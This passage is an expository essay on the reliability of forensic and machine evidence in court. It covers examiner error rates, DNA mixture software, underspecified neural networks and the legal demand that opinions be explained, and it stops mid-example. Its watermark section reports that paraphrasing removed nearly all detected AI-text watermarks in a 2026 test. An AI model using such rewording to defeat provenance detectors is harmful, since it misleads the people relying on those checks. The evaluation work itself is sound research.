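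The latest replication agrees with the FBI study. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) tested 156 examiners on prints from the FBI's newer and larger database, which can return more similar prints from different people. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) counts 11,394 responses to different-source pairs and 2,830 to same-source pairs. False identifications made up 0.2 percent of the different-source responses, and false exclusions made up 4.2 percent of the same-source responses. One participant made most of the false identifications, so the rate would have been far lower without that person.

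### Firearms and the inconclusive answer

Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, gave 173 examiners 8,640 comparisons, half bullets and half cartridge cases. The FBI Laboratory team deliberately made the task hard. Most of the guns had parts made one after another in the same factory, so their marks were likely to look alike, and the ammunition was steel, which takes marks poorly. The estimated false positive rate was 0.66 percent for bullets and 0.93 percent for cartridge cases.

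Both estimates count inconclusive answers as comparisons without error. Examiners gave an inconclusive answer for 65 percent of the pairs of bullets fired from different guns, so excluding those answers from the denominator would greatly raise the error rate for these pairs.

| Study | False positives among all comparisons | Among conclusive comparisons only |
|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues, fingerprints | 0.15% (6 of 4,083) | 0.17% (6 of 3,628) |
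| Miami-Dade, fingerprints | 3.0% (42 of 1,398) | 4.2% (42 of 995) |
| Hicklin and colleagues, fingerprints | 0.2% | about 0.3% |
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 0.70% (20 of 2,842) | 2.0% (20 of 981) |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 0.92% (26 of 2,835) | 1.9% (26 of 1,401) |

(The firearms figures are simple proportions. The published estimates differ slightly because they allow each examiner a different error rate.)

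PCAST would report the right-hand column, because evidence against a defendant usually comes from a conclusive comparison. PCAST gives an extreme example, a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests. Its error rate is 1 percent of all tests, but every conclusive answer is wrong. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) makes the same objection to a study of handwriting examiners, whose false positive rate rises from 3.1 to 3.6 percent when inconclusive answers are excluded.

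Monson and colleagues reply that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source, so the answer cannot be false, and that such answers protect suspects from mistaken identifications. Some critics go further than PCAST and count inconclusive answers as errors of the process when the true source is known. Their view has some merit, since an inconclusive answer leaves an innocent gun owner under suspicion when the right answer would have cleared him.

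A jury weighing a reported identification can use a likelihood ratio, which doesn't require deciding whether an inconclusive answer is a mistake. In the bullet comparisons, examiners reported an identification for 76.6 percent of pairs from the same gun and 0.7 percent of pairs from different guns, so an identification was about 109 times more probable if the gun was the same. The calculation uses every comparison, including the inconclusive ones, but it assumes that examiners are as cautious at work as they are in a study. If they call hard pairs inconclusive when they know someone is testing them but give definite answers in real cases, the ratio is too high.

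### Who takes the test

The examiners in these studies knew they were being tested. Most had volunteered, and better examiners may be more willing to volunteer. Ulery and colleagues had no list of American fingerprint examiners from which to draw a random sample. In the firearms study, 256 examiners expressed interest and 173 took part. Examiners were free to drop out when they saw how much work the study involved.

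Missing answers may be a bigger problem. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) found in data from two studies that examiners who made disproportionately many errors also left disproportionately many items unanswered. In simulations, ignoring this pattern could make the error rate look far lower than it was.

Other differences between study and casework have the opposite effect and tend to make the estimates too high. The test pairs were often harder than usual, and the examiners worked without the second opinion that many laboratories require. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Slipping test samples into ordinary casework, so that examiners cannot tell which cases are real, would come closest to answering this question. In 2016, PCAST hoped that large laboratories would widely use such blind tests within five years, but did not yet think it realistic to require them.

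### What an error rate can prove

Suppose that a method makes no errors in 300 tests. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the probability of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An honest witness would therefore tell the jury that the error rate could be as high as about 1 percent. When a large number of tests produces no errors, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate upper bound on the error rate. After 100 tests without an error, the bound is 3 percent. After ten, which is too few for the shortcut, it is 26 percent. To support the claim of one error in 11 million, the FBI would have needed about 33 million tests with known answers and no mistakes.

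The bound accounts only for chance in the selection of test cases. It assumes that each test is an independent draw from the cases that matter, but 300 answers from a handful of examiners are not independent draws. Monson and colleagues found strong evidence that examiners differ in their error rates, and about 80 percent of the examiners in their study made no errors on bullets. An average rate therefore overstates the error rate for most examiners and greatly understates it for a few. The bound also doesn't account for unsuitable test cases, such as X-rays with hospital markers that reveal the diagnosis.

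A low error rate can also coexist with a high chance that a particular positive result is wrong. Take a test with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, and use it on 100,000 people, of whom 1 in 1,000 has the condition it looks for:

- Of the 100 people with the condition, 95 test positive.
- Of the 99,900 without it, 999 test positive.
- Of the 1,094 positive results, 95 are right, which is 8.7 percent.

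A positive result raises the probability that the person has the condition from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, so it is informative but still much more likely to be wrong than right. If half the people tested had the condition, 99 percent of positive results would be right. The likelihood ratio is 95 in both situations (0.95 divided by 0.01), and only the base rate differs.

Base rates in criminal cases depend on how the police found the suspect. In the FBI study, 99.8 percent of identifications were correct, but 59 percent of the comparisons involved prints from the same finger. Ulery and colleagues point out that such pairs are much more common when detectives already suspect someone for other reasons than when a computer has picked out the closest prints in a database. A judge can therefore learn a method's error rate before trial without learning how likely its answer is to be right,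 and jurors may reasonably disagree about the base rate.

### Predictors that the law already accepts

Long before machine learning, American courts were relying on predictors that nobody could explain. Some of their decisions concern the admissibility of expert evidence, and others concern searches by lawyers or the police, where Rule 702 does not apply.

In *Kumho Tire*, the Supreme Court gave an example of an opaque human expert whose testimony a court might admit: a perfume tester who could tell 140 odours apart at a sniff. The Court did not expect the tester to explain how. It suggested asking whether others in the field would recognize the tester's preparation as acceptable, which is a question about professional standing. An experiment with unlabelled bottles would measure the tester's accuracy more directly.

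In *In re Commitment of R.S.* (2002), New Jersey sought to confine a sex offender after his sentence, and the state's experts had used actuarial scales to estimate whether he would reoffend. These scales award points for recorded facts and convert the total into the reoffending rate of past offenders with similar scores. Static-99, a widely used scale, has ten items, including the offender's age, his earlier sexual offences and whether any victim was a stranger. Anyone can follow the addition, but the scale has little theory behind it because researchers chose the items for their correlation with reoffending. The New Jersey courts applied the general-acceptance test and allowed experts to use the scales as part of the basis for their opinions. The scales were moderately accurate; Static-99 had an AUC of 0.71 in its developers' samples, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

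Courts had earlier admitted forecasts with weaker support. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), two psychiatrists had told a Texas jury deciding whether to sentence Thomas Barefoot to death that he would commit more violence if he lived. Neither had examined him, yet one put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two times in three. The Court held that the Constitution did not forbid the testimony, since the defense could expose its weaknesses and the jury could weigh them.

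A forecast that is wrong two times in three may still carry information, because if only one person in ten would go on to be violent, being right one time in three is better than chance. But that accuracy would justify telling the jury that the chance of violence was one in three, and the psychiatrist said it was 100 percent. *Barefoot* was a constitutional ruling ten years before *Daubert*, so it does not establish that such testimony would satisfy Rule 702 today. Still, a system that ranked evidence by measured accuracy would have admitted the scales more readily than the psychiatrists' testimony.

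Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, came closest to validating a model by its output alone. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the parties had to search about three million emails for documents relevant to a discrimination claim. Peck approved the defendants' proposal to use software that learns from lawyers' decisions on a sample and then ranks the rest. He had written earlier that he might be "less interested in the science behind the 'black box'" than in whether the software achieved high recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the software finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Lawyers can estimate both by checking random samples, including a sample of what the software rejected.

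Peck also held that Rule 702 and *Daubert* did not apply, because the software only found documents. No expert would present its rankings to a jury as evidence, and the judge would rule on the admissibility of each email separately. His decision is therefore a precedent for trusting an opaque model to find documents that people can then read. If a model concluded that a scan shows pneumonia, jurors could not check that conclusion themselves.

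### Drug dogs

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a police dog called Aldo signalled at the door handle of Clayton Harris's truck. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo had learned to detect. The Florida Supreme Court required the police to justify the search with records of the dog's performance in the field, including its false alerts. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that if a genuine organization has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a court may presume that the dog's alert gives the police probable cause to search, unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary.

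Justice Kagan's opinion gave good reasons for preferring controlled tests to field records. When a dog misses drugs in a car, the police usually do not search it, so they never discover the mistake. When a dog alerts and the police find nothing, it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. A controlled test avoids these problems because someone knows where the drugs are.

Handlers' beliefs can affect the alerts that detection-dog teams report. Lisa Lit and colleagues (2011) sent 18 drug- and explosives-detection teams through a series of rooms in a church. They told the handlers that red paper in some of the rooms would mark a target scent. There were no drugs or explosives anywhere, so every alert was false. The teams completed 144 searches and reported at least one alert in 123 of them. They reported more alerts at the red paper than at places where the researchers had hidden sausages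 and tennis balls to attract the dogs.

Because the handlers reported the alerts, the experiment could not show whether they had cued their dogs, as von Osten cued Clever Hans, or had seen alerts that never happened. Either way, a team that would follow an officer's suspicions on the road could score very well on a certification test if the handler knew where the drugs were. Under *Harris*, a defendant can argue that the test was too lax or that the handler cued the dog, but certifiers are not required to hide the drugs' location from the handler or to include rooms without drugs. The experiment supports adding both safeguards, though the test would still count only right and wrong alerts.

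### Testing AI watermarks before a trial

Researchers have begun testing the reliability of AI watermarks before courts have come to depend on them, whereas forensic scientists tested the reliability of fingerprint examiners only after a hundred years of convictions. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model adds to its choice of words so that software can later recognize the text as machine-made. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three methods (KGW, Unigram and SynthID-Text) and compared the results with the Daubert factors.

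KGW shows how such evidence works. As the model writes, the software divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, using a rule that depends on the previous token (a word or part of a word), and nudges the model towards green tokens. The detector counts them and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Ordinary text should score near 0, and the detector reports a watermark above 4.

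For each method, the researchers generated 30 watermarked texts, tested human-written text for false positives, and had a small language model paraphrase the watermarked texts.

| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered watermarked texts missed | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |
| Detected watermarks lost after rewording | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |

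Tamim and Khan concluded that all three methods satisfy the Daubert factors of testing and peer review, fail on error rate and standards, and have only partial general acceptance. They explained that the error rates can be measured but are too high and too dependent on the set-up for an expert to apply them to a particular document.

Their experiment was small. The 100 reworded KGW texts, for example, were versions of only nine originals. The team also tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text, which may perform differently from the one Google uses. Above all, the texts were only 50 tokens long. If half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs at least 40 green tokens (80%) to score above 4, whereas a 200-token text needs 129 (64.5%). The short length may therefore explain much of the failure to detect unaltered text.

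False positives and false negatives also matter differently in court. Rewording lets a guilty student or forger escape detection, but it does not cause a detector to flag an innocent person's text. KGW detected 30 percent of watermarked texts and flagged none of 237 human ones, which puts its false positive rate below about 1.3 percent if those tests were independent. On these figures, a positive result is more than 20 times as likely for a watermarked text as for a human one, so it could be useful evidence even though a negative result means little. For the tested version of SynthID-Text, the ratio is less than 4.

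Detection rates are very different under other conditions. Tamim and Khan cite a larger study by Liang and colleagues (2025), in which SynthID-Text was detectable in 99.8 percent of unaltered texts and in about half after moderate rewording. In the same study, the detection rate for KGW under one form of attack was 86 percent with one language model and 33 percent with another. An expert who quotes an error rate for "watermark detection" would have to specify the language model, the length of the text and any later changes to it.

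## Whether test results carry over to the case in hand

An error rate is specific to the conditions under which researchers measured it. If they tested a watermark detector on texts of 50 tokens, a judge with a 500-token essay in evidence needs to know whether the same rate applies. In American law, this question falls under *Daubert*'s requirement of fit and Rule 702(d), and the draft federal rule on machine-generated evidence has a note about whether the test circumstances were similar to those of the case. PCAST used the term *validity as applied* for evidence that someone properly used a valid method in the case at hand, on material within the range researchers had tested.

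### From the tests to the case

An expert who quotes a measured error rate for a particular result relies on three premises:

1. In tests on cases with known answers, the method erred at a certain rate.
2. The present case is like the tested cases in certain features.
3. Those features are the ones that affect how often the method errs.

Validation studies supply the error rate, and an expert can often measure a sample to check that it resembles the tested ones. Experts seldom state the premise that the features they compare are the ones that matter, and it is the hardest to support. Every case differs from the tested cases in countless ways, so judging likeness requires some idea of which features the model uses. The number of cells in a DNA sample matters, but the day it reached the laboratory does not, because the test works by copying DNA from cells. For the pneumonia network of Zech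 and colleagues, a radiologist might have found that a new patient closely matched the test patients in age, symptoms and image quality, although the network was responding largely to which hospital system had taken the X-ray.

A single error rate can also hide large differences between kinds of case. Suppose a laboratory makes 1 error on 900 good samples and 19 errors on 100 poor ones. Its overall error rate is 2 percent, but its rate for poor samples is 19 percent. The laboratory can report both rates only if it recorded the quality of each sample, which it would have done only if it suspected that quality mattered.

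### How DNA mixture software produces a ratio

When several people have handled an object, a swab picks up a mixture of their DNA. Forensic laboratories compare people at a standard set of locations in the genome. At each location a person has two alleles (variants of the DNA), one from each parent. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele work out which combinations of people could have produced a mixture, a method called probabilistic genotyping:

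1. The laboratory copies the DNA at each location and produces a chart of peaks. The position of a peak identifies an allele, and its height indicates how much of that allele was present.
2. An analyst estimates how many people contributed and enters that number along with the chart.
3. The software tries many combinations of alleles and amounts of DNA for the contributors. It scores each combination by how probable the observed peaks would be if that combination were true, allowing for alleles that the copying missed and for false peaks.
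4. It calculates how probable the peaks are if the suspect contributed, and how probable they are if an unrelated stranger contributed instead. The figure for the stranger depends on how common each allele is in the population.
5. It divides the suspect's figure by the stranger's to get a likelihood ratio for each location, and multiplies the ratios together.

Suppose that at one location the software considers three possible pairs of alleles for the smallest contributor. It gives the pair 12 and 14 a score of 0.6, the pair 12 and 12 a score of 0.3, and the pair 14 and 14 a score of 0.1. These pairs occur in 6, 4 and 2 percent of the population, and the suspect has 12 and 14. Then:

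likelihood ratio = 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.6 / 0.05 = 12

Seven locations like this one would give a combined ratio of 12⁷, or about 36 million. If slightly different settings halved the ratio at each location, the result would be 6⁷, or about 280,000. Modest differences in modelling can therefore greatly change the final number. People choose some of the settings, and *When algorithms testify* notes that an analyst oversees the important decisions.

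### Two rulings on the tested range

In the gun case that reached the Sixth Circuit as *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), STRmix attributed 68 percent of the DNA to one person, 25 percent to another and 7 percent to a third, whose profile matched Gissantaner's. The third person's share was about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), or eight or nine cells. With so few cells, chance strongly affects which alleles the copying picks up. The trial judge excluded the result. Duke Law (2020) reported that the judge focused on the Michigan State Police laboratory's failure to validate the software properly for a sample this complex.

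The Sixth Circuit found that the laboratory had tested the software on harder samples than Gissantaner's. In one test mixture, a contributor supplied only 4 percent of the DNA, and in another, only 26 picograms. A third mixture had a contributor who supplied 3.2 percent and 32 picograms, and a sample from a closed case had one who supplied 4 percent and 10 picograms. The FBI had also tested the software below both the percentage and the amount in Gissantaner's case. The court concluded that the laboratory had reliably applied the method.

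The court compared the case with the tests on two features known to make mixtures difficult, and the case fell within the tested range on both. But the laboratory's data on similar mixtures did not include the likelihood ratios or the false positive rates, and the 99.1 percent success rate in excluding non-contributors came from a separate study. The court therefore knew that the laboratory had tested the software on samples like this one, but not how often the software had been wrong on them. The government had offered more data, which the trial judge declined, and the Sixth Circuit left the remaining doubts to cross-examination. The Sixth Circuit was applying the old wording of Rule 702, and under the 2023 text a judge could more easily treat missing false positive rates as a gap in the prosecution's proof.

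The court also found it puzzling that anyone would trust STRmix to measure a 7 percent share and then doubt its results for 7 percent shares. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a tool can correctly show that an amount is small and still be unreliable for amounts that small. For example, a kitchen scale can correctly show that a pinch of saffron weighs less than a gram but be too coarse to weigh it.

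In *People v. Hillary*, a 2016 New York murder case, Judge Felix Catena excluded STRmix results because of the laboratory rather than the sample. The State Police laboratory had produced the DNA data, and the New Zealand institute that developed STRmix had run the software on it. According to the court's *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (2016), John Buckleton, one of the developers, conceded that the New York laboratory had not internally validated STRmix for its casework samples. Internal validation tests a program with a laboratory's own equipment and procedures, while developmental validation tests the program in general. Catena excluded the evidence even though, by STRmix's account of the ruling, he accepted that the program had passed developmental validation and that scientists generally accepted it. The prosecution then complained that it had been given no chance to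 present evidence on internal validation. Catena rejected the complaint in his *Decision and Order Renew and Reargue DNA* (2016), noting that he had questioned prosecutors directly about the issue twice that August.

The ruling makes sense if the choice of laboratory affects errors, and there is good reason to think it does, because peak heights depend partly on a laboratory's chemicals and instruments. In *People v Bullard-Daniel*, another New York case from 2016, the court admitted STRmix results from the Erie County laboratory. According to midpage's summary, the laboratory's director had testified about its internal validation.

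### When two programs disagree

In *Uncertainty in Probabilistic Genotyping of Low Template DNA* (2023), William Thompson described a federal criminal case in which analysts ran STRmix and TrueAllele on the same item of evidence. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the suspect not being a contributor. TrueAllele gave ratios of between 1.2 million and 16.7 million in favour of the suspect being one, depending on the reference population. Thompson traced the difference to modelling choices, the threshold for treating a peak as real, the estimated share of the DNA from each contributor, and an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some locations.

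This case is notable because the programs disagreed, so it cannot show how often they do. Other comparisons have found much smaller differences. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that the ratios from STRmix and a third program, EuroForMix, generally differed by less than a factor of ten for mixtures. But supporters of both programs in Thompson's case could cite many validation studies, and those studies could not show which program was right about this sample.

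The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reached a similar position in its review of the field, *DNA Mixture Interpretation*. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for the task, but consider it inappropriate to apply any general statement about reliability to a specific case, because so many variables affect the result. They say a laboratory needs validation data from known samples of similar complexity. They also say no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends on the analyst's assumptions and the program's model. Several forensic laboratories invited the NIST team to inspect their validation data privately, but the team declined because it wanted the data to be public and because readers would have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

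Courts have drawn different conclusions from the review. In *Russell*, an unpublished 2024 decision, the Ninth Circuit relied largely on the NIST draft when it held that admitting STRmix evidence without a *Daubert* hearing was not harmless error. In *United States v. Anderson* (2026), the Third Circuit declined to follow that reasoning, pointing out that the final review no longer contained a passage on the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. The final version still criticizes the shortage of public data, but the court held that peer review and general acceptance were enough.

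*Anderson* also concerned DNA on a gun. TrueAllele had given a ratio of 11.5 trillion, and its maker then ran five unaffiliated programs on the same data and got similar ratios. This is better evidence about the case than another general validation study, because it shows that the result does not depend on one program's modelling choices. It does not rule out an error that affects all six programs, such as a mistake in the laboratory's chart. The government's expert also cited a false positive rate of 0.005 percent from *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014), a study of real cases. He estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion for a ratio as high as Anderson's. No laboratory could run enough tests to observe such a rate, so the estimate depends on a statistical pattern continuing far beyond the data.

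### Whether wider testing is enough

If researchers test a method on enough cases drawn at random from those it will face, the average error rate holds for those cases, whatever features the method relies on. This is a strong argument for judging a method overall without knowing which features matter. But a court has a particular case and usually knows something about it, such as that the suspect contributed 7 percent of the DNA. The average error rate may be a poor guide to cases of that kind. Random samples of real casework also lack known answers, and the kinds of cases a method faces can change after the study ends, as they did for models A and B in the hospital example.

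Forensic scientists have tried to answer this with larger studies. PCAST had found that published evidence supported the DNA programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. Bright, Richards and colleagues (2018) replied in *Internal validation of STRmix™* with results for 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories, according to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*.

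A study of 2,825 mixtures is large, but it cannot cover every combination of conditions. Butler and colleagues list five factors that make a mixture complex: the number of contributors, small amounts of DNA, similar shares from each contributor, damage to the DNA, and overlapping alleles. If each factor had only four levels, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and the study would average fewer than three mixtures for each. Ruling out an error rate above 1 percent takes about 300 error-free tests, so doing this for every combination would take about 307,000 tests.

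Laboratories do not need that many tests because they know roughly how the factors work, which lets them draw conclusions about conditions they have not tested. Less DNA makes a mixture harder to interpret, so good results at 10 picograms are a reason to expect good results at 49. With an opaque model, the conditions may have no such order of difficulty. A new brand of camera is not obviously harder or easier for the model than the old ones, so tests on four brands may be a poor guide to results on a fifth.

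### Equal scores and different models

Researchers at Google tested a similar situation. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that score equally well on the usual test. They illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns: the number of people that each patient infects per day (β) and the number of days that a patient stays infectious (D). Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data reveal only that difference. Two sets of values can fit equally well:

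| β | D | Early growth per day | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 days | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | about 30% |
| 0.45 | 4 days | 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 | about 12% |

More early data would not show which forecast is right, even though nothing in that data is misleading. Training has to result in one of the forecasts, and which one may depend on something arbitrary, such as the starting values.

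D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The classifiers averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The average fell to 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated images, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger network, trained first on a much bigger collection of images, did better overall but varied in the same way.

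In a medical example, the researchers trained ten models, again differing only in their random starting values, to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. Two of the models gave similarly accurate probabilities for the four camera types used in training but behaved quite differently on the fifth.

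These networks are now several generations old, but the epidemic example shows that the problem does not depend on a particular design. A validation study therefore describes only the trained model it tested. If the developer retrains the model, even on the same data, the new version may match the old one's test score and still behave differently on the kind of material in the case.

### Taxi routes with detours

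A model can also do well on a task until the task changes slightly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random ones. Given a start and a destination, each had to produce a route using only streets that exist. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one.

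| Chance of a forced detour at each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The two models performed equally well without detours, and 97 percent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. But its training data contained no examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn. The average training route had nearly 40 turns, so a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn would affect about a third of such routes. About the same share failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

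Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the street map. The map they reconstructed from the randomly trained model's routes contained physically impossible streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later partly overturned that conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). They could identify the taxi's position from the same model's internal activity with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. When they altered the internal signal for the position, the model usually chose its next turn as if the taxi were at the new place. The model had a good map and used it, but it sometimes failed to track the taxi's position.

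This happened mostly under conditions that were rare in training, especially when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of one test. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the success rate from 63 to 72 percent when detours were frequent and deliberately unhelpful. In the models trained on shortest routes, however, the same method identified the position reliably for only 13 to 17 percent of intersections, so the original diagnosis still looks right for them.

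Changes to training can help, but a model with a more accurate map may not be much better at finding routes. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict their own next internal state as well as the next word or turn. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small taxi models, one trained this way and one trained the usual way. With the new training, the share of street connections they could recover from the model rose from 82 to 95 percent, but the success rate on detours rose only from 77.5 to 78.5 percent.

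The detour tests showed that the models could fail, and the internal analysis showed when. To judge whether the randomly trained model's 99 percent success rate applied to a particular journey, someone would now check how many moves the taxi had made and how far it still had to go. Few people would have thought to check both from the test scores alone.

### What a court can ask for

A judge can investigate whether an error rate applies to the present case without fully knowing how the model works. The judge can ask the party offering the evidence which features are known or suspected to affect errors, what values of those features the tests covered, and where the present case falls. For a DNA mixture, the features include the number of contributors and the smallest contributor's share and quantity of DNA. For a medical image, they include the camera and the hospital. If the case lies outside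 the tested range, the expert needs a reason for extending the result to it. Without one, there is the kind of analytical gap that *Joiner* allows a judge to reject.

The court can also ask how the model performed on the subgroup the case belongs to. The answer would have supplied the figures missing in *Gissantaner*. But subgroups are often small. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten skin-disease models by patients' skin type and had only 109 images for one type, too few for a reliable comparison. If a method makes no errors in 20 tests on samples like the one in the case, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

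Tests under changed conditions can expose a dependence that the ordinary test misses. Researchers can change the whole test set, for example by using a new camera, or edit a single detail, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse photographs. A DNA laboratory can dilute a known mixture step by step, or rerun the case sample with a different assumed number of contributors. Researchers have also begun to search for failures systematically. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses sequences designed to make a model break the rules of its domain. The tests should use the same trained version of the model that produced the evidence, with the same settings.

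## The demand that an opinion be explained

Even if a party has measured a model's error rate and shown that the rate applies to the case, the other side can still object that nobody has explained the model's answer. American courts do not take an expert's conclusion on trust, and lawyers can use the same rule against a model that gives conclusions without reasons.

### The analytical gap

The rule's best-known statement comes from *General Electric v. Joiner*. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia who had smoked, developed lung cancer after years of work on transformers, some of which contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. His experts blamed the PCBs, partly because infant mice had developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. The experts also cited four studies of people. The researchers in one had declined to blame PCBs for the extra cancer deaths they found.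 In another, the increase was not statistically significant. The third did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also been exposed to other possible carcinogens.

The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts. It accepted that experts often extrapolate from existing data, but held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert" (Latin for "he himself said it"). Joiner's experts relied on real studies but left an analytical gap between those studies and a conclusion about an adult with a much smaller exposure.

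Judges still exclude experts on this ground. IADC's *Supplement to Amended Rule 702 in 2025* (2026) describes *Zurbriggen v. Twin Hill*, in which airline workers claimed that chemicals in their uniforms had made them ill. Their toxicology expert used test data to classify some of the chemicals as irritants and sensitizers. A federal judge in Illinois ruled in April 2025 that the expert had misused the data, because the results did not suggest that any of the chemicals had caused a reaction.

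The rule-makers applied a similar demand to experience in their 2000 note to Rule 702. A witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for the opinion, and how the witness has reliably applied it to the facts. The judge must do more than "taking the expert's word for it". Their example is a police officer who interprets code words in a drug deal. The officer can say that dealers regularly use such words to hide what they are doing, and that he learned what the words mean through long experience of their conversations.

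The demand makes most sense for opinions that nobody can test. No one could count how often Joiner's experts had been right about the cause of a patient's cancer, because the true cause of a single cancer is rarely known. Without a record of right and wrong answers, a judge has little to assess except the expert's reasons. A model that has answered thousands of questions with known answers does have such a record.

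### The argument against opaque models

Applied to a model whose calculation nobody can follow, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An expert opinion is reliable only if someone can show how it gets from the data to the conclusion.
2. Nobody can show how an opaque model gets from its input to its output.
3. The output is therefore not a reliable opinion, and the judge must exclude it.

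Some lawyers come close to endorsing this demand. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for criminal defense lawyers, Resch calls opacity the fundamental problem with AI-enhanced video. But courts have not applied the argument consistently to older software. Nutter observed in 2019 that no court had yet rejected the DNA program TrueAllele for being a black box, even though its creator had never revealed his complete methodology.

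### Proof of a cause without a mechanism

Epidemiologists often conclude that something causes a disease before anyone knows how. If the first premise required a known mechanism, courts would have to exclude their evidence.

In the same 1995 Bendectin opinion that criticized experts for offering only their assurances, the Ninth Circuit wrote that a plaintiff can prove causation "even when we don't know precisely how the damage occurred", if there is compelling proof that the suspected agent must have caused it somehow. The court gave the example of 50 people who eat at a restaurant and come down with food poisoning that night, from which one can infer that something was wrong with the food even if none is left to analyse.

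The inference is strong because chance is very unlikely to explain the illnesses. Suppose 100 people ate at the restaurant and 1 person in 1,000 falls ill in this way on an ordinary night. We would then expect 0.1 cases among the diners, not 50. There could still be another cause. If all 50 had come from a wedding where they ate oysters, the restaurant might not be the source, and an investigator would compare them with diners who had not been at the wedding. She could do all this without identifying the germ.

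Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician whose 1965 guidelines for inferring causes are still widely used, thought that a biologically plausible mechanism was helpful but that one could not demand it, because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day.

The Bendectin experts lost because more than thirty published studies had failed to show that the drug caused birth defects, and they did not adequately explain how they had reached the opposite conclusion. The court was asking why anyone should believe that Bendectin caused the defects, not how it might have caused them. The first premise is sound if it requires experts to explain their inference from the evidence, but false if it requires them to explain the mechanism.

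### An expert who can explain the tests but not the answer

In a hypothetical malpractice case, a neural network has marked a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia. An expert on the network describes the images its developers used to train it. She also reports a test on new images from five other hospitals, in which the network detected 90 percent of pneumonia cases and wrongly flagged 5 percent of healthy patients. The patient's X-ray is similar in quality to the test images and came from a type of machine included in the test. Covering the markers at the edge of the X-ray did not change the network's answer, but the expert cannot say what in the lungs led to it.

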